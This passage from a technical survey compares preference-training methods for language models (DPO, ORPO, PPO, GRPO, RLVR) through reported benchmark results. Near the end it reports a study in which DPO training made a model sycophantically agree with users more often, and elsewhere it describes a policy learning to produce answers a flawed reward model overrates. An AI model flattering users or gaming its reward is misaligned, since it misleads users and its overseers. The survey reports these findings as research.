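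In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical material at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as "non-attitudes", meaning people had no preference because the material gave them nothing to judge, and 32% as preferences made up on the spot. The cases were selected for their inconsistency, so these percentages don't show how often ratings reflect no real preference overall.

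In PluriHarms, people rated pairs of prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently. In 16.7% of these paired ratings, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

People who were less consistent than the median also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove this bias, and it violates rDPO's assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. But the consistent raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will look consistent because her scores have little room to vary.

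Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from ratings, and they accept that comparing two concrete answers may be easier than rating, especially when one answer is clearly better. They leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model. If it did, DPO could use the same filtered data. But the filter needs repeated or near-identical questions, which most preference datasets lack.

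### Should developers discard close pairs?

Empty labels are hard to identify, so developers often look for pairs with similar ratings instead. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three rating-gap bands and found that performance fell as the gap narrowed.

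Pang and colleagues argue that the common practice of discarding pairs whose answers are close in quality wastes good answers, because the model can still learn how to write a good answer from a pair that reveals little about which one is better. They sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest, train with DPO on those that differ clearly, and finish with supervised training on the chosen answers from roughly the closest tenth. Their method, MixDPO, is unrelated to Imai and colleagues' method of the same name.

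The benefit depended heavily on the test and the cut-off. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Raising the cut-off from half a point to one point sent about a quarter of the pairs to supervised training and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 6.5%, well below ordinary DPO.

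In a separate test, supervised training on the closest pairs gave a better length-adjusted win rate than dropping them. Training on these pairs makes sense when both answers are good, but a rule based only on the gap between the answers also makes the model imitate the better of two poor ones.

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with ORPO on the original UltraFeedback and on a cleaned version, which gives a rough check on whether cleaning a real dataset helps. The win rate on AlpacaEval 1, which compares answers with those of an older model, rose from 87.92% to 91.41%. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares them with GPT-4 Turbo's, it rose only from 11.33% to 12.20%. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 12% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the gain on AlpacaEval 2 could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show which faults in the original data mattered.

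### Answers outside the dataset

Even with perfect labels, DPO gets no guidance about answers that nobody compared, which makes likelihood displacement possible. IPO's fixed target doesn't remove this weakness, as a simple case from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows. There are three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the dataset compares only the first two. If the first always wins and beta is 1, IPO's target is for the first answer to be 1.65 times as likely as the second. A policy meets that target if it writes them 62% and 38% of the time, but also if it writes them about 6% and 4% of the time and writes the third answer, which might be excellent or dangerous, the other 90%. In practice, the policy's starting point and how its network generalises determine what happens to answers outside the data.

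A dataset has good coverage when it contains answers like those the policies under consideration would write. To measure coverage, Chowdhury and colleagues describe answers with numerical features. Their coverage number is the largest ratio, across all combinations of features, of the variation in a policy's answers to the variation in the starting model's answers. The number of pairs needed grows in proportion to this number, so the effects of poor coverage and wrong labels multiply. A coverage number of 10 with 20% wrong labels requires 28 times as many pairs as a coverage number of 1 with correct labels. The result applies to a simple class of policies and assumes that the starting model wrote the answers, which is often untrue of public datasets.

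The data for the earlier supervised stage matters as well. In an experiment with film reviews, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) added low-quality answers to that stage's data but not to the preference pairs. DPO then got less reward at the same KL divergence from its reference model, and it caught up only at a divergence of about 10.

### Training one code model on another's mistakes

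Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, compared familiar and unfamiliar answers, labelling both in the same way. Two code models, CodeQwen1.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, each wrote eight solutions to every problem in a set of programming problems. Solutions that passed the tests became chosen answers and those that failed became rejected ones, giving about 3,000 pairs. The researchers then trained each model with DPO, once on its own pairs and once on the other model's. The table shows the percentage of benchmark problems solved at the first attempt. Benchmark versions marked with a plus use many more tests per problem.

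| Model and training pairs | MBPP | MBPP+ | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, before DPO | 74.3 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| with its own pairs | 76.5 | 67.7 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| with CodeQwen's pairs | 73.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 69.5 |
| CodeQwen1.5, before DPO | 78.3 | 66.7 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| with its own pairs | 80.4 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| with DeepSeek-Coder's pairs | 79.9 | 68.3 | 86.0 | 79.9 |

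Training on CodeQwen's pairs lowered DeepSeek-Coder's scores on three of the four benchmarks. The drops were only about one point, and HumanEval has just 164 problems, so the model's changes there amount to one or two problems. CodeQwen still improved when it trained on DeepSeek-Coder's pairs. More consistently, both models scored higher on every benchmark when they trained on their own pairs than on the other's.

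One explanation is that a model's own rejected answers contain the mistakes it tends to make. Another model's failures may already be so unlikely for it that training against them prevents no mistakes it would actually make, while the updates still disturb its other answers.

### What online DPO repairs

Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, and answers from another model or an earlier version are off-policy. Miao and colleagues sampled each model's pairs once, before training, so the pairs gradually became off-policy as the model changed. Online DPO avoids this by sampling new answers from the current model throughout training and having a judge label them.

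In the three-answer example, suppose the third answer is bad and the policy writes it 90% of the time. Nearly every new comparison would involve that answer, and the judge would reject it, so online DPO would soon make it rare. Fresh answers therefore supply the missing coverage where it matters most. But they don't correct a judge who prefers the wrong answer or enlarge the set of policies that the network can represent.

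The main drawback of online training is that it needs more labels. Three passes over 60,000 fixed pairs use 60,000 labels, but the same number of online updates would need 180,000. The model also has to generate text throughout training, which ordinary DPO doesn't require. For code, labels are easy to get by running tests. On open-ended tasks, people can rarely label fast enough, so developers usually use a reward model or another language model as the judge.

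Using a reward model to score new answers brings back much of what DPO removed. The reward model was trained on old comparisons, and the new answers may be unlike any it has seen. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify the assumption that it can still score them accurately as one of the two main assumptions behind RLHF. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, both PPO and online DPO will train the policy to produce more answers of that kind, which the same reward model will then overrate again. With either method, fresh human labels on a sample of the policy's current answers can reveal the problem.

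## How do single-loss methods perform on mathematics, code and other multi-step tasks?

A program can accurately label answers to mathematics and coding problems by checking the final result or running tests. But a solution may take dozens of steps, and a single label covers all of them.

### One label for many steps

An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so each DPO update gives the same weight to every token in a pair:

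$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta \, s \, \Big[ \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \; - \; \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}) \Big]$$

DPO gives each pair of responses a single weight, so if a rejected ten-step solution goes wrong at step 8, the update pushes down the seven correct steps before it as hard as the mistake. Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps caused a result.

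DPO pushes down the correct steps in a failed solution along with the wrong ones, but averaging over many solutions helps offset this. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time, and its failed solutions still contain about 8.5 correct steps on average. When DPO pairs correct solutions with failed ones, the correct version of a step appears in every chosen answer and in 85% of the rejected ones. The upward and downward pushes on that step mostly cancel, leaving a net upward push about 15% as large as if the step appeared only in chosen answers.

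Training still pushes the model towards correct steps on average, but the push gets weaker as solutions get longer. With 100 steps and a 99% chance of getting each one right, the model solves the problem about as often (37%), but the net push on each correct step is only 1.6%. Long solutions therefore need far more samples.

Checking only the final answer can also reward a faulty solution, for example when two arithmetic errors cancel out. *DRA-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training models for mathematics, notes that current training and benchmarks largely ignore whether the steps are valid.

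A separate reward model has the same limitation if it gives each complete answer a single score, as reward models usually do. PPO can do better because its value function estimates the expected reward partway through an answer. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1, and a mistake lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.1. The advantage measures how much better or worse a step turned out than expected, so PPO can give the mistaken step an advantage of −0.6.

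How precisely PPO assigns credit to individual steps depends on a setting, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, each step's advantage is the change in the value estimate, as in this example. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the final reward minus the estimate before the step, so the correct steps in a failed solution also get negative advantages. The estimates may also be wrong, because the value function is a trained network.

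Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for mathematics, has no value function. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

In the formula that *EFRame* (2025) gives for GRPO, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, for example, each token in a correct answer gets 1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO therefore assigns credit within an answer as coarsely as DPO does.

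Labeling only the whole answer makes learning slower and less stable, but it can still work on very long answers. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a small Microsoft model for mathematics. In early runs, correct solutions to the same problem ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens, and each solution received a single reward. Training was unstable until they made several changes, including selecting problems with more uniform solution lengths. The final model improved on all three of their benchmarks.

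### Labelling partial solutions

Step-level DPO gives the model more precise feedback while keeping the same loss. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a version called pDPO in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*. pDPO cuts a solution off partway, has the model complete it several times, and scores the partial solution by the average result. If eight of ten completions succeed from one partial solution but only two of ten succeed from another, the first becomes the chosen answer in a new pair.

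Sampling several completions of a partial solution and counting how many succeed gives an estimate of what PPO's value function predicts. This needs no extra network, but the model has to generate much more text. Scoring five points in one solution with ten completions each takes 50 completions, and the scores are still noisy. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten completions has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

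Jiao and colleagues compared the two kinds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, using real test cases from APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. LiveCodeBench is a separate benchmark of newer problems.

| Training | APPS, all | Introductory | Interview | Competition | LiveCodeBench |
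|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.4 | 37.8 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| then DPO on whole solutions | 16.3 | 36.2 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 22.9 |
| then pDPO | 16.9 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 6.1 | 22.9 |

pDPO, which adds labels for partial solutions, scored 0.6 points higher than ordinary DPO on APPS but showed no improvement on LiveCodeBench. It scored about a point lower on two easier benchmarks. pDPO also added training pairs, so the small gain on APPS may not come from better credit assignment.

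### PPO succeeds at competitive programming where DPO fails

The strongest evidence against DPO on hard tasks comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024). They trained Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on APPS and on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the largest model solved. An APPS problem counted as solved if at least one of five programs worked. For each CodeContests problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and ten of those that passed the public tests were run on the hidden tests.

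| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

On APPS, PPO and iterative DPO both used test results instead of a learned reward model. PPO's reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. Iterative DPO sampled five programs per problem and used the tests to label them. A learned reward model therefore can't explain PPO's lead.

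Xu, Fu and colleagues trained a model with plain DPO on the correct and incorrect programs supplied with CodeContests rather than on programs the model wrote itself. After one pass over the data, the model solved no problems and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. This could be an extreme case of likelihood displacement on off-policy data, but they did not report how the answers' probabilities changed. The collapse tells us little about how well a stable DPO run could learn to program.

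They also prove that the policies minimising DPO's loss include every policy PPO could find with a reward model fitted to the same pairs. The loss also has minimisers that PPO's KL penalty would rule out, such as policies that favour answers the reference model would never write.

The failure of iterative DPO is more informative because the method trained on the model's own programs with accurate labels. It scored below supervised fine-tuning at every model size. On introductory problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.9% with iterative DPO and 30.0% with supervised fine-tuning. But the method used only five samples per problem, so for many problems the model probably produced no correct program. In those cases the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset instead. Their DPO loss also had no supervised term on the chosen answers.

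PPO's success depended heavily on tuning. With batches of 64 and no advantage normalisation (rescaling the advantages within each batch), the 34-billion-parameter model solved only 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, less than half the score of supervised fine-tuning and well below that of iterative DPO. Normalisation raised the score to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and gradual updates to the reference model to 44.4%. With the smallest model, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning.

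The gap was smaller on ordinary dialogue. When GPT-4 compared answers from PPO and DPO, it preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. It preferred PPO to iterative DPO in 36% of cases and iterative DPO in 28%.

### A smaller lead on ordinary preference pairs

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used. On average, PPO led by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Across all 11 benchmarks, its average lead was 0.7 points.

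The averages hide large differences between datasets. Before preference training, the model scored 47.8 in reasoning and 45.1 in coding.

| Preference dataset | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
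| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Most of PPO's lead in reasoning comes from Nectar, a dataset of model-written answers. Without it, the average lead is 0.3 points. PPO's lead in coding is more consistent, with higher scores on all five datasets. On three of them, DPO lowered coding scores below the starting model's, which PPO never did. PPO's average lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3.

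Ivison and colleagues suggest that PPO's gains in reasoning come partly from models writing out their steps. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to do this on reasoning and mathematics problems, even without an example to follow. PPO can reward the habit when it appears in a sampled answer, whereas DPO depends on whether the habit distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones in the dataset.

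Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same pairs also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.0% to 58.0%. The average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mixture that included mathematical data greatly improved the reward model's own benchmark score, but the resulting policy did slightly worse on GSM8K.

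The choice of data affected scores more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets, and that 9.5-point difference is much larger than the average gap between DPO and PPO. The comparison between DPO and PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because PPO also used a reward model, answers generated during training and more computation.

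### Chat preferences teach little mathematics

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared only single-loss methods, training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO. KTO learns from answers marked individually as desirable or undesirable. CPO adds a supervised term and drops the reference model, so it resembles ORPO. The researchers concluded that the four methods do little for reasoning but improve mathematical problem-solving.

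The evidence for the second claim is mixed. The paper reports clear gains on GSM8K when all the methods except IPO started from the pretrained model without a separate supervised stage, but its table also includes results for methods that started from a version of Mistral that could already follow instructions.

| Training | Average of seven reasoning tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.3 | 37.7 |
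| DPO | 70.3 | 33.6 |
| IPO | 70.3 | 38.1 |
| KTO | 70.6 | 38.3 |
| CPO | 68.0 | 38.5 |

DPO lost 4 points on GSM8K, and the other three methods gained less than 1. The reasoning tests mostly cover common sense and short logical or causal judgements, so they don't measure how the methods handle long solutions. The training pairs were also general chat answers, labelled without checking whether the mathematics was right, so the methods could hardly learn from them to avoid mathematical mistakes.

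### Changing the loss on the same checked pairs

DPO did much better in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). The accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat rose from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH (a set of harder problems), and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions).

In each round on GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to every training problem. Solutions with the correct final answer became chosen answers, and the others became rejected ones. The researchers included the dataset's human-written solution among the chosen answers, in case the model had found none of its own. This gave between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs per round. They trained on these pairs with DPO and a supervised term, then used the new model to write the next round's solutions:

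$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the chosen solution's length in tokens, and the reference is the previous round's model. The GSM8K experiments use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

They also trained on the first round's data with each part of the loss alone, which shows how much the supervised term contributed.

| Training on the first round's solutions | GSM8K accuracy |
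|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Supervised term only, correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO only | 61.8% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1% |

Combining supervised training and DPO in one loss worked much better than using either alone. Supervised training on correct solutions also made wrong ones more likely, as Hong and colleagues found when they developed ORPO. DPO alone made the correct solutions less likely. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Running supervised training first and then DPO did not help, reaching only 60.3%.

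The supervised term is divided by the solution's length, which keeps its gradient small. For a 100-token solution at the start of training, it increases DPO's gradient toward the chosen answer by only a fifth. The 11-point gain came with the same preference pairs and no reward model, so a small change to a single loss can matter as much on a multi-step task as replacing it with reinforcement learning.

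### Fresh solutions and extra computation

Later rounds raised accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. To test whether more data alone explained this, Pang, Yuan and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in the first round. That raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. New solutions from the updated model therefore helped more than extra pairs from the old one. The gains shrank with each round, probably because every round used the same 7,500 problems.

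Each of those rounds required generating about 225,000 solutions, 30 for each problem. Generating more solutions can also improve results without any training. Taking the most common answer from 32 solutions to each test problem raised the original model's accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7%, nearly the accuracy the model reached with a single answer after one round of training. It raised the final model's accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7%.

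Comparisons between DPO and PPO rarely give both methods the same amount of computation for sampling. In the competitive programming experiments, iterative DPO trained on five samples per problem, while PPO kept sampling throughout training and needed large batches to work well. PPO made good use of that computation, but its lead doesn't show that DPO would have failed with as many fresh programs.

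### Better checks with the same loss

Checking an answer requires a known solution or a set of tests, which many problems lack. Jiao and colleagues used models to supply them. For mathematics, they first treated GPT-4o's answer as correct, and later the most common answer among the trained model's own solutions. For code, they had a language model write test inputs, ran several programs on each input, and took the most common output as the expected one. They then trained on pairs of whole and partial solutions with the DPO loss.

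With this method, Mathstral-7B, an open mathematics model, improved its accuracy on MATH from 58.3% to 68.6%. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 3.1 points of the gain, GPT-4o's answers for 5.3, and two rounds with the model's own majority answers for the other 1.9. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained less, rising from 53.8% after supervised training to 57.8% after six rounds of preference training. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder's score rose from 21.1% to 24.6%, and about half of that gain came from supervised fine-tuning.

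The number of tests made a large difference. APPS supplies about five tests per training problem, and Jiao and colleagues generated about ten. The table compares runs of the same method with different tests.

| Tests used to label programs | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Real tests, about 5 per problem | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Model-made tests, about 10 per problem | 17.4 | 23.4 |
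| Model-made tests, no more than the real ones | 14.8 | 21.1 |

Preference training made the model worse when it used fewer model-written tests. Only 63% of these tests had the right expected output, so a small set gave unreliable labels. Extra tests also catch more faulty programs. A program that fails on 30% of inputs would pass five random tests 17% of the time, but ten only 3%.

The loss stayed the same in this experiment, which shows that the quality of the check can determine whether DPO helps or harms. PPO would learn from the same faulty checks if developers used them as its reward.

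### Reinforcement learning with a loss much like DPO's

Developers now often finish training with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. This can resemble DPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that GRPO with such rewards amounts to a contrastive loss with adaptive weights, which makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

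The weights follow from GRPO's formula. If a fraction $p$ of the sampled answers is correct, each answer's advantage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \ \text{ if correct}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \ \text{ if wrong}$$

Multiplying each advantage by the share of answers that receive it gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in both cases. The total upward push therefore equals the total downward push, as it does in DPO. The signal is strongest when half the answers are correct and disappears when all or none are. DPO on checked answers also gets no signal when all or none are correct, because it needs at least one correct and one wrong solution to form a pair.

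Xu, Peng and colleagues encountered this gap with hard mathematics problems, some of which took 128 attempts to solve once. They kept all the correct solutions and an equal number of wrong ones, which made the training data even more like preference pairs.

The main remaining difference is that GRPO keeps sampling from the current model, so it can correct a bad answer that training has made more likely. It also limits how far each update can change the policy. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has neither safeguard, but repeated rounds of DPO on newly checked solutions provide much of the benefit of fresh sampling. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, describes such rounds as a way to improve reasoning and cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 that used them.

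### Where DPO fits in current training

Developers of open models often use DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the name RLVR, describes a recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Xu, Peng and colleagues used the same order for Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, after training the model on many solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table shows scores after each stage.

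| Model and benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B, HumanEval+ (code) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Tülu 3 405B, AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, MATH-500 | 89.3 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
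| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, GPQA Diamond (science) | 48.3 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

For Tülu 3, DPO greatly improved chat but lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 7.4. For Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, DPO improved scores nearly as much as reinforcement learning did on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and more on MATH-500. The MATH-500 difference is partly because the model already scored 93.6%, which left reinforcement learning little room to improve it.

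The labels probably explain much of the contrast between the two models. Tülu 3's DPO stage used general preferences between its own answers and those of other models, while the DPO stage of Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning used correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The models also differ greatly in size, since Tülu 3 has 405 billion parameters and Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning has 3.8 billion.

Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning's preference pairs came from DeepSeek-R1, although training on another model's pairs worked poorly for code in Miao and colleagues' experiments. The pairs may have worked better here because the small model had already learned from many of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so its own answers had become more like them. Xu, Peng and colleagues added reinforcement learning after DPO because a fixed dataset limits what a model can learn from DPO. Each stage starts from the model the previous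 stage produced, so the table doesn't show how well reinforcement learning would have worked without DPO.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from a later Ai2 project on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, reports gains at each training stage for the version that reasons step by step. The team found that DPO improved this model beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone could achieve and prepared it well for reinforcement learning. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, so a DPO stage is useful but not strictly necessary.

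The three-stage order is a poor predictor of a model's ability. Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 also went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports consistent improvements from RLVR. Yet the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 solved 0.9% of AIME 2025 problems, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of the same size, solved 78.1%. Any effect of the preference loss is small compared with this gap. The newer model had better pretraining data, long worked solutions in its fine-tuning data and much more extensive reinforcement learning.

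DPO can also introduce problems that later reinforcement learning does not remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it, and that the rate stayed high through RLVR. The DPO data included 125,000 of the pairs built from a large and a very small Qwen 3 model, and 125,000 pairs labeled by a GPT judge. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the pairs chosen by model size.

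## What does ORPO lose by merging supervised and preference training?

ORPO merges supervised and preference training, which removes a stage, but each update then has to teach the model both how to answer and which answers are better.

### How the two terms share the work

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a length-averaged likelihood of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.3. ORPO's supervised term is then 0.916. The odds ratio is 1.56, so the preference term is 0.496. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the preference term adds only about 0.05, or 5% of the total loss.

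Shares of the loss are not shares of the gradient, though. The derivative that Hong and colleagues give for the preference term shows how hard each update pushes on the two averaged log-likelihoods:

$$\text{chosen, up: } 1 + \frac{\lambda\,\delta}{1 - P_w}, \qquad \text{rejected, down: } \frac{\lambda\,\delta}{1 - P_l}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{1 + \text{odds ratio}}$$

The 1 comes from the supervised term. $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.39, the upward push is 1.07 and the downward push is 0.06. The preference term therefore supplies 6% of the upward push and all of the downward push.

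The preference term's influence can also grow during training. Most prompts have many good answers, and the model can't predict which one the dataset contains, so part of the supervised loss never goes away. Once the model has learned what it can from the chosen answers, the supervised gradients from different examples largely cancel out. A small preference term could then determine the direction of the model's updates, even if the supervised loss is still 0.9.

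Early in training, a model trained with a small $\lambda$ mostly learns to imitate the chosen answers. This is a risk when the chosen answer is only slightly better than the rejected one. If two 300-token solutions differ only in one step, which the rejected solution gets wrong, the supervised term gives that step no more weight than any other part of the chosen solution.

### The case for a mild penalty

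Hong and colleagues tested their claim that a mild penalty on rejected answers is enough. When they replaced the odds ratio with a ratio of probabilities and trained on UltraFeedback, the log probability of the rejected answers quickly fell below −4, which is a probability under 2% per token. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit.

They also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$. The table shows how the answers' log probabilities changed and the balance of the two terms in the example above.

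| $\lambda$ | Preference term's share of the loss | Upward push divided by downward push | Chosen answers in training | Rejected answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 19 | Rose | Did not fall |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4.7 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | 35% | 3.0 | Fell | Fell |

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the setting used for ORPO's main Mistral models, the rejected answers never became less likely, and the chosen and rejected answers stayed close in likelihood. At 1.0, both kinds of answer became less likely, so ORPO's supervised term doesn't always prevent likelihood displacement. The outcome also depends on the model and data. In the much smaller OPT-350M, trained on HH-RLHF with $\lambda$ at 1.0, the rejected answers became less likely, while the likelihood of the chosen ones rose about as much as in ordinary supervised training.

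The stronger penalty had mixed effects on the answers. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored by GPT-4, the model trained with $\lambda$ at 1.0 did worse than the one trained at 0.1 on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better on role play, the humanities and general science questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that a large $\lambda$ fits the model too closely to the style of the chosen answers, which helps with open-ended writing but not with questions that have a definite answer. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so these results are a weak basis for choosing $\lambda$.

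### ORPO's original results

Hong and colleagues' main results are win rates on the two versions of AlpacaEval.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), supervised fine-tuning | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, supervised fine-tuning then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2 Chat (7B) | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2 Chat (13B) | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7B), ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
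| Zephyr beta (7B) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral (7B), ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% |

These are strong results for a single training stage on about 61,000 preference pairs. On this benchmark, ORPO made the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 at least as good as Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model, which Meta trained with RLHF. ORPO also roughly matched Zephyr beta, a version of Mistral trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

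ORPO's reported results give limited evidence about the effect of merging the stages. The Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr scores come from a public leaderboard, and those models' developers used different training data. The Phi-2 comparison is closer, but its DPO baseline seems weak. Hong and colleagues gave the baseline one pass of supervised training and three of DPO, while ORPO had up to ten passes. The same DPO recipe on Llama-2 produced answers they couldn't evaluate. They see this as evidence that ORPO learns quickly from limited data, but it could equally mean that one supervised pass was too little preparation for DPO.

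They ran a more direct comparison on three OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model as the judge.

| Model size | ORPO beats DPO, HH-RLHF | ORPO beats DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO also beat PPO in 66% to 86% of comparisons, although PPO's reward model had only 350 million parameters. ORPO's lead over DPO grew with model size, but the largest of these models is very small by current standards, and Hong and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

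The benchmarks mostly test fairly short answers to one or two prompts. On MT-Bench, the better of the two Mistral models scored 7.32 out of 10, comparable to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 Chat. Hong and colleagues report that their models were weak at coding and mathematics, and suspect that UltraFeedback contains too little of either. They did not train Mistral with DPO on the same data, so their results don't show whether ORPO's loss contributed to the weakness.

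### Refusing harmful requests

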